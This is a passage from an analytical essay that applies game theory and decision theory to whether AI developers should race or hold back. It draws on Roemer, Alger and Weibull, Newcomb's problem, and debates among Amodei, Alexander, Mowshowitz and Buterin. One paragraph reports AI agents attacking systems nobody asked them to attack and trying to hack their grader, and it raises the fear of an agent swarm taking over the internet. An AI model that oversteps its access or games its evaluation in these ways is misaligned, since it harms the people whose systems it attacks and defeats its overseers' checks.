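*Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) turns this kind of reasoning into a way of solving games. Players are in a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to change their contributions by the same proportion. *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2018) gives a simpler version for players in identical positions, in which each player takes the action she would like everyone to take, judging only by her own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, she does better if both cooperate than if both defect, so she cooperates.

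Roemer proves that players who reason like this avoid the tragedy of the commons. Suppose several boats fish a lake, and each catches less the more the others fish. They have all settled on the common level of fishing that each likes best. No other pattern of fishing could then make one boat better off without making another worse off. If one could, the boat that fished least in that pattern would do better still if all the others cut back to its level. It would then prefer that common level to the one it had chosen as the best, which is a contradiction.

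With additive harm, each of the five laboratories ends up with −1.5 if they all proceed and 0 if they all hold back, so Kantian laboratories hold back. With threshold harm, each gains 0.5 if they all proceed, so they proceed. Under Roemer's rule, the laboratories take into account the harm they do to one another but not the harm they do to the other 1,995 parties.

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) calls the connection between Kantian equilibrium and Kant's own ideas "quite loose" and suggests that the concept may be closer to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. A rule utilitarian would also count the losses of the 1,995 bystanders and tell all five laboratories to stop.

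Roemer does not claim that this reasoning is rational in a game that strangers play only once. He thinks that people need trust, which they build through experience, and that many are "conditional Kantians" who will recycle or go on strike only if enough others do. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, a later reply to his critics, he concedes that he had been ambiguous about whether his approach is rational or moral. The difference matters for the fifth laboratory because, if it is sure that the other four will proceed, it has no trust to rely on, and only a moral duty could give it a reason to hold back.

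### Partly moral developers

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe people who care partly about their own payoff and partly about doing the right thing. Such a person chooses the action with the highest value of

*u* = (1 − *κ*) × (her actual payoff) + *κ* × (her payoff if the other person acted as she does)

The number *κ* (kappa) is her degree of morality. It runs from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for a pure Kantian.

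Suppose two developers face a threshold harm and one of them is certain to proceed. Let *b* be what the other gains by proceeding and *H*, here, the harm she herself bears. If she proceeds, she gets *b* − *H* both in fact and in the imagined case, so *u* = *b* − *H*. If she holds back, she still loses *H* in fact but would lose nothing if both held back, so *u* = −(1 − *κ*)*H*. Holding back has the higher value when *κH* exceeds *b*. If *b*/*H* is 0.001, any *κ* above 0.001 is enough.

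With a benefit of 1, a harm to her of 1,000 and a *κ* of 1 per cent, the values are these:

| | Actual payoff | Payoff if both acted alike | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −1,000 | 0 | −990 |
| Proceed | −999 | −999 | −999 |

She holds back and gives up 1, but the other developer still causes the whole harm, so nobody is better off. She knows this when she decides, because *κ* measures how much she cares about following a rule that she would want both of them to follow, not how likely the other developer is to copy her. The condition *κH* > *b* has the same form as the earlier condition *qH* > *b*, in which *q* was the chance of being decisive. So she acts as if she had a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm, although she believes she has none.

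This attitude is much more useful when both developers have it. Each then prefers to hold back regardless of what she expects the other to do, so doubts about each other cannot lead them both to proceed. Such doubts could still lead two altruists to proceed, because they would be in a stag hunt.

*Homo moralis* can also behave differently in a prisoner's dilemma. Alger and Weibull give an example in which mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player, mutual defection is worth 3, and a lone defector gets 7 while the other player gets 2. Players always defect if *κ* is below a quarter and always cooperate if it is above two thirds. Between those values, they cooperate some of the time, and more often as *κ* rises.

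The formula came from a theory of evolution. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences natural selection would favour if people couldn't see each other's preferences. They found that the stable value of *κ* depends on how much more often people meet their own kind than they would by chance. It is zero among strangers who meet at random and one half between siblings. If people can recognise one another's groups, one version of the model predicts some morality within a group and none between groups. This is discouraging for rival companies or countries, although we can't tell which motives are right from which ones survive.

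### More than two developers

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* extends the formula to larger groups. A person imagines that each of the others, independently, switches to her rule with probability *κ*. If four rivals are proceeding and the harm is a threshold harm, all four would have to switch for it not to occur. The chance of that is *κ*⁴, so she holds back only if *κ*⁴*H* is larger than *b*. If the harm to her is again 1,000 times her benefit, the results are as follows:

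| Number of developers | *κ* above which she holds back, though all the others proceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 50 | 87% |

Each figure is 100 per cent minus the tipping belief for a group of that size. The paper cites laboratory studies in which the average *κ* was 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.14. An average participant would therefore hold back against one rival but proceed against four. Those studies involved small stakes, so they are a weak guide to what the head of a company would do.

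When harm is additive, each imagined switch removes some of the damage, so a single person who did not switch would matter much less. In the prisoner's dilemma among the five laboratories, each product harms every party by 0.5. A laboratory that holds back avoids 0.5 from its own product and an imagined 4*κ* × 0.5 from the others' products. The total exceeds the benefit of 1 if *κ* is above 25 per cent, whatever the other four actually do.

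### Harm that the developer does not bear

So far *H* has been the developer's own loss. In the original example that loss is 0.5 and the benefit is 1. *κ* × 0.5 is less than 1 for every *κ* up to 1, so even a pure Kantian of this kind would proceed. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* acknowledges that a person with these preferences judges a rule by what would happen to her if others followed it, and so leaves out harm that she does not experience herself. Damage to animals or future generations counts only to the extent that living consumers care about it.

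A laboratory can avoid this result by universalising and also caring about other people. If it gives other people's losses 1 per cent of the weight of its own, it counts the loss of 1,000 as 10.5. Against a single rival that was certain to proceed, it would then hold back if *κ* were above 9.5 per cent. Altruism determines how large the laboratory considers the harm, and *κ* determines how much weight it gives to preventing that harm in a world where others act as it does.

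The same paper finds that "somebody else will do it" can excuse even a person who universalises if the government caps total emissions, sells tradable permits and returns the money equally to everyone. If many people bought fewer polluting goods, the price of permits would fall and others would buy more, so emissions would stay the same. The paper shows that with a strict enough cap, there is an equilibrium in which moral consumers who understand the system buy exactly what selfish ones would. If the cap is loose, a sufficiently moral consumer may still buy less, because emissions would fall below the cap if everyone did the same. The fifth laboratory cannot use this excuse because it faces no cap.

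### Which choice to universalise

Everyone who universalises has to decide what counts as acting in the same way. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, show how much can depend on this. Two people contribute to a public good, and each person's well-being rises with the size of the good and with the money she has left. To compare results, we can multiply the two. If the poorer person starts with 10 and the richer with 20, their model gives these results:

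| | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Result for poorer | Result for richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for herself | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Each gives the same share | 5 | 10 | 75 | 150 |
| Each keeps the same amount | 2.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Equal shares and equal remainders both treat the two people alike, but the richer person prefers equal shares and the poorer prefers equal remainders. In this model, equal shares leave the poorer person worse off than no cooperation whenever the richer has more than 1.25 times as much. Sloev and Lianos find that a gift from the richer person can sometimes make cooperation benefit both.

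Unequal laboratories would have the same disagreement. Suppose one has 100 units of computing power for research and another has 40. The leader might propose that both cut their research by half, which would keep it well ahead at 50 to 20. The follower might propose a common ceiling of 40, which would not require it to cut anything. Grillo (2026) offers a different theory of universalisation, which guarantees that everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium. That would rule out any plan that left the follower worse off than it would be in the race, but the laboratories could still disagree about which of the remaining plans to adopt.

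Sometimes the best result requires people to act differently. Alger and Weibull give an example in which two people each choose one of two actions. If they choose the same action, both get nothing, and if they choose different ones, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. A pure Kantian cannot want everybody to take the same action, so she chooses at random, and two such people average 0.75 each. If they first toss a coin to decide who takes which action, they average 1.5 each. Similarly, if the world would be best off with exactly one developer, "develop only if you win the draw" would be a good rule for everyone, but "develop" and "hold back" would not.

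The timing of choices also matters. A laboratory could want everyone to follow the rule "hold back unless somebody else has already proceeded", because if everyone did, nobody would proceed, just as under the rule "always hold back". But if somebody breaks the rule, a developer facing a threshold harm can still gain *b* by proceeding too. So a Kantian who sees a rival's product on sale may have no reason to refuse to build her own. The result that a *κ* of 0.1 per cent is enough applies when developers cannot see one another's moves and can only hold back or proceed.

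### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in essays first published in 1983, argued that rational people can cooperate without a moral rule. He asked twenty friends to choose once, without consulting one another, whether to cooperate or defect. Each person's choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

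Hofstadter reasoned that since everyone was rational and had the same problem, they would all reach the same answer. Each would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, so a rational person should cooperate. He called this *superrationality*. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he adds that this involves only the belief that all rational thinkers reason the same way, not any "mystical kind of causality".

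Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each. The result shows that a person who assumes other intelligent people will reason as she does can be wrong. It does not refute the argument, because the friends may have reasoned badly.

It also doesn't follow from everyone reasoning alike that anyone should cooperate, only that all twenty players will cooperate or all will defect. A player could accept this and still think she should defect, since defecting earns her more whatever the others do. To conclude that she should cooperate, Hofstadter needs a view about how she should use the fact that her choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

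### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers usually discuss that issue using Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put either $1 million or nothing into a closed box. An open box next to it contains $1,000. You may take only the closed box or take both. The predictor put in the million only if it expected you to take the closed box alone.

Under *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000, so you should take one. Under *causal decision theory*, you should choose the act that has the best effects. That means taking both boxes, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and you get $1,000 more either way. Fourny (2017) notes that taking both boxes fits the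 reasoning behind a Nash equilibrium, which treats each person's choice as independent of what has gone before.

We now apply the evidential theory to a fully altruistic laboratory facing a threshold harm. *H* is again the loss to everyone, and *q*ᵣ is the chance that nobody else develops the technology, given that this laboratory refrains.

- If it proceeds, the harm is certain, so it expects *b* − *H*.
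- If it refrains, the harm occurs unless nobody else proceeds, so it expects −(1 − *q*ᵣ)*H*.

The laboratory should therefore refrain if *q*ᵣ*H* is larger than *b*. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1,000, it should refrain if *q*ᵣ is above 0.1 per cent. If it proceeds, the harm occurs whatever the others do, so their choices in that case do not affect the decision.

A causal decision theorist uses the same formula with a different probability. She estimates from all her present evidence how likely the others are to hold back, without supposing that she refrains. Suppose there is only one rival, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it reasons exactly as this laboratory does and will make the same choice. Otherwise, the chance that it holds back is only 0.01 per cent. On the evidential theory, *q*ᵣ is about 5 per cent and the laboratory should refrain.

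On the causal theory, the answer depends on what the laboratory expects to do. If it thinks it is equally likely to proceed or refrain, the chance that the rival holds back is about 2.5 per cent, and the laboratory should refrain. If it is more than about 98 per cent sure that it will proceed, that chance falls below 0.1 per cent, and the laboratory should proceed. Either decision can therefore be self-confirming, much as a group of altruists can settle into either equilibrium of a stag hunt. The evidential theory always favours the better equilibrium.

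Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree more clearly when the laboratories are selfish and face the prisoner's dilemma. A causal theorist proceeds whatever she believes about the others. An evidential theorist holds back if her doing so is strong enough evidence that others will too. Each product, including her own, lowers her payoff by 0.5, and developing her own adds 1. On the evidential view, she should therefore hold back if the number of the other four laboratories she expects to hold back is more than one higher if she holds back than if she proceeds.

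### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* in 2017. On their view, a person should choose as if she were deciding the result of her reasoning everywhere that same reasoning occurs. If two laboratories use the same decision procedure, they will reach the same conclusion, so each should pick the one that is best for both to reach. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* connects Hofstadter's argument with timeless decision theory, an earlier version of this idea, because both start from the fact that people can consider how similar their reasoning is to other people's.

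Functional and evidential decision theory have the same implications for exact copies but can differ when agents are similar in other ways. Suppose two laboratories depend on the same investor. If one holds back, this suggests that the investor has lost interest, so the other will probably hold back too. An evidential theorist may count that as a reason to hold back. A functional theorist does not, because the investor's money, not shared reasoning, links the two decisions. Many evidential theorists would reply that the laboratory already knows how much the investor has offered it and that, given this, its own choice provides no further evidence about what its rival will do.

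### One developer who is different

Suppose that four altruistic laboratories reason exactly alike and a fifth will proceed whatever they do. With threshold harm, *q*ᵣ is then zero. If one of the four holds back, that is strong evidence that the other three will too, but the fifth causes the whole loss anyway, so the evidential theory implies that all four should proceed. Functional decision theory and Regan's cooperative theory imply the same.

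As before, a 0.5 per cent chance that the fifth will stop is enough to reverse this. It is enough even if there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other three will all hold back when this laboratory does, because *q*ᵣ is then 0.3 per cent, three times the break-even figure.

When each product adds to the harm, the argument for holding back can still apply if one developer reasons differently. For example, four selfish laboratories might reason alike while a fifth is certain to proceed. If the four hold back, each loses 0.5 from the fifth product. If they proceed, each gains 1 and loses 2.5 from the five products, for a net loss of 1.5. Each is better off by 1 if all four hold back, so an evidential theorist holds back even though the fifth laboratory will not. A fully altruistic laboratory would hold back here regardless of whether the others reason as it does.

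*Homo moralis* treats the stubborn developer differently, because she imagines everyone else switching to her rule with probability *κ*, including the developer she knows never will. If she cares enough about the rule, she won't contribute to a threshold harm even when it is certain to occur. Williams and Glover disagreed about whether this kind of restraint is admirable or pointless in the case of the chemist in the weapons laboratory.

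### How similar real developers are

The evidential argument depends on how closely other developers' choices match one's own. Laboratories that hire people with the same training, use the same forecasts and face the same investors probably reach similar decisions more often than they would by chance. But they differ in how much they expect to gain, how dangerous they think the technology is, and which government they answer to.

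With threshold harm, the correlation between rivals' chances of thinking like this laboratory matters as much as the size of those chances. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all four rivals think like the laboratory and will choose as it does, *q*ᵣ is at least 10 per cent, a hundred times what an altruist needs to refrain. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of thinking like the laboratory, and those who do not are certain to proceed, *q*ᵣ is only 0.01 per cent and the laboratory should go ahead. For it to refrain, each rival's chance would have to be about 18 per cent. The figure for *κ* in a group of five is the same, but *κ* measures a moral commitment rather than a belief about the rivals.

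How much a laboratory can infer about others from its own decision to hold back also depends on its reason. If new tests have alarmed it, other laboratories may well see similar results and stop too. But if it holds back because Hofstadter persuaded it, its choice is evidence mainly about the few other developers who accept his argument, since those who have never thought about decision theory will not be reasoning the same way. Once a rival has released its product, the laboratory's choice is no further evidence of what that rival will do.

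The evidential theorist has an advantage over the Kantian in that she does not have to decide which description of her choice to universalise, because the facts determine which other choices match hers. In practice those facts are hard to discover, since two laboratories might make the same decision about safety tests but opposite decisions about release.

### The charge of managing the news

Causal decision theorists accuse evidential theorists of managing the news, or choosing an act because it would be a welcome sign rather than because it would do any good. A selfish laboratory that holds back in the prisoner's dilemma gets encouraging evidence about its rivals but doesn't cause any of them to hold back. Its payoff is 0.5 lower than if it had developed the technology, whatever its rivals do.

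The charge is less damaging when the laboratories are altruistic and the harm is a threshold harm. Whether proceeding is better then depends on what the others do, so a causal theorist who is unsure about them may also hold back. The two theories lead to different choices mainly when a laboratory is already almost sure that it and its rivals will proceed, but still thinks its rivals would have held back if it had been the kind of laboratory that holds back.

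Evidential theorists answer that their reasoning gets better results. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, and four like-minded laboratories that hold back end up with −0.5 each instead of −1.5. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for their disposition to take one box, and that each of them would still have left with $1,000 more by taking both. Functional decision theorists say they are not merely choosing the act that would be good news, since the same reasoning produces their own decision and their rival's. Critics doubt that one laboratory's reasoning can determine what a rival decides.

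Kantians can ignore this charge, since a Kantian who holds back does not expect her choice to be a sign of anything. But she has to answer the charge that keeping to her rule can deprive people in need of a gift without benefiting anyone else. This happens if every rival is certain to proceed and the laboratory would have given its gain of 1 to those people.

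## Whether a careful developer should compete with careless ones

Holding back may make a disaster more likely if a careless rival then finishes first. A developer that considers itself unusually careful can therefore claim, as George could in Williams's example, that taking part reduces the harm.

### A test for taking part

Suppose that only the developer that finishes first can cause a disaster. If one of the existing rivals wins, the risk is *r_o*. If the careful laboratory wins, the risk is *r_c*, which is lower. Entering the race raises the laboratory's chance of winning by *w*. But, as in many of the formal race models, its entry also makes the others hurry, and this adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. Entering lowers the total risk only if

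*w*(*r_o* − *r_c*) > *d*

Suppose a careful laboratory would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the race if it entered (*w* = 0.2). The risk of disaster is 20 per cent if it wins (*r_c*) and 30 per cent if another developer wins (*r_o*), but its entry speeds up the race, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk (*d*). If the laboratory stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it enters, its care lowers the average risk to 28 per cent, but the faster race then raises it to 31, so entering does net harm. If the disaster would do everyone 1,000 units of harm, entering adds 10 units of expected harm.

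A modest change to any of the figures reverses the answer:

| Increase in chance of winning | Its own risk | Risk added by a faster race | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 3 points | +1 point |
| 40% | 20% | 3 points | −1 point |
| 20% | 10% | 3 points | −1 point |
| 20% | 20% | 1 point | −1 point |

A laboratory with a one in five chance of winning would prevent only 6 points of risk even if its system were perfectly safe, because a rival would still win four times in five. If the laboratory's entry added more than 6 points of risk, no amount of care could justify entering on these grounds.

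For a developer already in the race, *w* is how much leaving would lower its chance of winning, and *d* is how much risk leaving would remove. Leaving may not undo all the haste that joining caused, since the developer cannot take back methods it has published and its staff may join its rivals. Suppose the laboratory has grown until *w* is 0.4, and *d* is only 2 points. Leaving would then add 4 points of risk and remove 2, for a net increase of 2 points. Someone could therefore believe both that a company should never have started and that it should not stop now.

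### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Several leading AI companies began with a version of this argument. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose founders had warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit. In December 2015 the two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

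Dario Amodei joined OpenAI the following year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but soon faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in it at all. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it at first, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

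OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and some people who later left OpenAI worried about OpenAI. If four companies enter the field one after another, each preventing 2 points of risk and adding 3, the total risk rises by 4 points even though every founder meant to reduce it. The history does not prove that new companies raised the risk, because nobody can observe how dangerous the field would have been with only Google in it.

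### Amodei's case

Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Safeguards affect whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and careful training and inspection affect whether people lose control of it. Amodei writes that developers can make these risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, *r_c* could be far below *r_o*.

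His strategy depends less on winning than the test above suggests. He wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and so become more careful. He says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Competitors can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

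To allow for this influence, let *t* be the reduction in the rivals' own risk that the laboratory brings about by example. This helps only when a rival wins, so entering lowers the total risk if

*w*(*r_o* − *r_c*) + (1 − *w*)*t* > *d*

In the original example, *t* has to be more than 1.25 points. A developer with no chance of winning could justify entering if it reduced its rivals' risk by more than 3 points. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post, gives some support for this effect. It calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But we can't infer from this, or from the interest in recruits, how many points of risk the influence removes.

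Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension and has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. One reason is the careful-developer argument applied to countries: he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks that developers can build AI safely, and that Anthropic should stop if it comes to believe otherwise. His last reason is the good AI could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who expects this does not see a benefit of 1 against a loss of 1,000, and might oppose even a ban that reliably stopped everybody.

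In that essay, published in September, Amodei nevertheless called for slower progress. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. His November essay added an outline for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

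### Alexander against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a broader case in October 2026 in a LessWrong post called "Against SURA". SURA is his name for a position he opposes, and stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It refers to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Alexander takes supporters of SURA to believe the following:

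- Such a company must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- Its employees should resign, whether they work on safety or on making AI more capable, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan if the race continues. He supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. The name comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Alexander classes every plan that does not seek a global pause as Plan C.

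In the version of Plan C that he wants to keep available, the most careful companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and use the lead to work on safety. They release their system just before less careful companies overtake them.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A is the best plan but will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that others comply. Plan C needs companies that care about safety and are near the front. If those companies stop and their most worried employees resign, less worried people will be in charge should Plan A fail. Alexander also believes SURA makes Plan A less likely.

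Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause would reduce the risk of disaster to 5 per cent. If the careful companies stay in the race, the chance of a pause is 10 per cent and the risk without one is 25 per cent, which makes the total risk 23 per cent. Suppose also that if they stop, the chance of a pause rises to 20 per cent, but the risk without one rises to 30 per cent because only careless companies are left. The total risk is then 25 per cent, so stopping makes things worse even though it doubles the chance of a pause. Stopping would reduce the total risk only if it raised the chance of a pause above 28 per cent.

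In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complained about people who falsely claim that a pause has to be unilateral. His argument is mainly about stopping permanently. Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that it doesn't work against a pause that ends if nobody else joins.

### Disputes about the numbers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A will probably fail and much of the hope therefore lies in Plan C. He also accepts that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA completely. But he thinks that many of the actions Alexander criticises help both plans, and that a moderate amount of stopping and warning would probably help even Plan C. He considers it obvious that leaving a major laboratory while raising the alarm helps. If he is right, what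 one engineer should do can differ from what all engineers should do together.

Alexander's description of SURA also combines jobs with different effects. An engineer who makes models more capable contributes mainly to *w* and *d*, while a safety researcher mainly helps lower *r_c*. An employee who accepts the test could conclude that the engineer should resign and the safety researcher should stay. In practice this conclusion is less clear, because safety research can also make a product more useful and so help the company race.

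Mowshowitz also argues that advancing AI leaves less time to prepare for its dangers. Suppose that research and better institutions reduce the risk by half a percentage point for every month before dangerous AI arrives. If a careful company brings that date forward by six months, it adds 3 percentage points of risk, which is the value of *d* in the original example. This also affects the comparison between Alexander's two plans. If the race is slower without the careful companies, and the risk is therefore 27 per cent rather than 30, stopping is as good as the other plan when the chance of a pause is about 18 per cent, instead of 28.

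Amodei's September essay gives some support to this objection, because he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that shortens that period does serious harm. Amodei can reply that time is more useful at some stages than at others. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how dangerous ones would behave. On this view, speeding up the early stages sacrificed little safety research. But it also gave legislators and the public less time to prepare, and their preparation depends more on how much time they have than on how capable the models are.

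People also disagree about how large a lead the careful company will have. CA23 describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to build the most capable AI that it thinks it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on safety research, and predicts that this lead will be less than a month. Suppose that the company's system starts with the same 30 per cent risk as its rivals' systems, and that each month of safety work reduces that risk by 2 percentage points. A five-month lead would reduce the risk to 20 per cent, as in the example. A one-month lead would reduce it only to 28 per cent, so a 0.2 chance of winning would prevent 0.4 points of risk rather than 2. The month would reduce the risk by more if AI systems could do the safety research much faster than people.

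Everyone in these disputes could in principle accept the same test and change their minds if the figures changed. CA23, for example, concedes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if there were almost no risk of building AI with the wrong aims. Mowshowitz respects the view that solving this problem under Plan C is close to hopeless, but isn't convinced of it. If that view is right, *r_c* is nearly as high as *r_o*, and a careful company barely reduces the risk by winning.

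### A plan that every side could adopt

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a reason that does not depend on these estimates. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he compares the plan with a message from an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants his own side to dominate. He writes that Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful but that the plans are nearly the same in practice. As he describes them, the reasoning behind both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first.

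Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's earlier essays. In one of them, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as debate with good rules, from weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing is the second kind, since a larger lead helps whoever holds it, right or wrong. He also appeals to the golden rule and to Kant, asking what would happen if everyone who felt certain of being right did the same.

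Suppose two companies considering a race each believe that their own system would carry a 20 per cent risk and the other's 30 per cent. Each expects an even chance of winning and knows that competition will add 3 percentage points to the risk. Each therefore expects that joining the race will lower the risk by 5 points, because its own system might win, and raise it by 3, for a net reduction of 2. If both systems actually carry a 25 per cent risk, racing raises the total from 25 to 28 per cent. Both companies applied the test correctly to the figures they believed, and neither had a selfish motive.

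Despite this example, a company that claims to be more careful than its rival may be right, and outsiders may be able to confirm that its safeguards are better. But it cannot cite its own confidence as evidence if its rival is equally confident. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer at length. Alexander favours bargains from which everyone gains. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people should then press the better side to surrender.

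He offers four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but does not want a country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter, but stays on it because bad people would dominate public debate if the good ones left.

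Alexander admits that none of these analogies is perfect. Their main weakness is that taking part adds little danger in most of them. One party or the other will hold office after an election whether or not anyone asks a candidate to withdraw, and a decent person who stays on Twitter does not risk destroying it. Nuclear weapons are closer, because a country can cause a catastrophe with its own arsenal. But a country can deter an attack with weapons it never uses, whereas Plan C requires the careful company to build the dangerous system and eventually release it.

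Ben Pace replies on LessWrong with comparisons in which the better side does the dangerous thing itself. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy. In another, a country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power, and another country races to make the same threat first. Pace asks whether a government that has foiled the first party in either case should reward the second or stop it too.

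Alexander's main difficulty is what a careful company should do when no government has stopped its rivals. These two cases leave that out, because in both the government has already defeated the worse side and can stop the better one. That makes *r_o* close to zero, so there is no need to accept the lesser evil.

Two of Pace's other comparisons avoid this problem. In one, a dangerously addictive social network is killing its users, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe after everyone has joined. In the other, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its rival's and slightly better at safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay or resign and condemn both companies. The test would support staying if the second device was safer by enough to outweigh the added danger of a faster race. Readers who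 think the employee should resign even then are relying on something other than total risk.

### Whether building it is wrong in itself

People who object to competing may be relying on a moral constraint, a rule against doing certain things even to prevent something worse. Mowshowitz says he does not generally judge acts by such rules, but that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in this way. He thinks the obvious first response is to stop and tell others to stop, and that anyone who continues needs a very good reason. He reports that Alexander lists the belief that racing is wrong in itself among the assumptions that would make SURA sensible.

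In the original example, if we leave out the effect of a faster race, the careful laboratory reduces the total risk from 30 to 28 per cent. It cuts the risk from its rivals by 6 points, to 24, but adds 4 points of its own. Someone who considers only results should approve, but someone who thinks a laboratory has a special duty not to kill people can object to those 4 points, however many its rivals would have caused.

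The laboratory might answer that the same people face both dangers. Each of them is safer when the total risk is 28 per cent, so they might all agree to let the laboratory take part if asked. Williams's other example is different, because Jim saves nineteen prisoners by killing the twentieth. The laboratory's answer works only if its figures are right. If the faster race raises the risk to 31 per cent, nobody has a safety reason to agree. Even at 28 per cent, people might reasonably insist that the laboratory ask for their consent first.

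A constraint also doesn't have to be absolute. Most people would make an exception to the rule against killing if the alternative were bad enough, and someone could accept Plan C if it reduced the risk from 90 per cent to 10 but not from 30 to 28. So two people can agree on every figure in the test and still disagree about whether to take part.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raises a different moral concern in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs, and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Such people would disagree with most others about what counts as a disaster. Suppose a laboratory puts *r_c* at 20 per cent, but also sees a 15 per cent chance that happy AIs will replace humanity, which it regards as a success. Most people would put its risk at 35 per cent, higher than its rivals'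 30. By their standard, the laboratory would make the world more dangerous by winning, even if it had estimated the chance of each outcome correctly.

Some people who want a careful developer to race have other motives. Amodei writes about human health, poverty and freedom, and Mowshowitz presents Alexander's case as an argument about survival. But the test treats *r_o* and *r_c* as chances of the same disaster, and outsiders cannot check a developer's figures unless they know which outcomes it has counted.

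### Who decides which developer is careful

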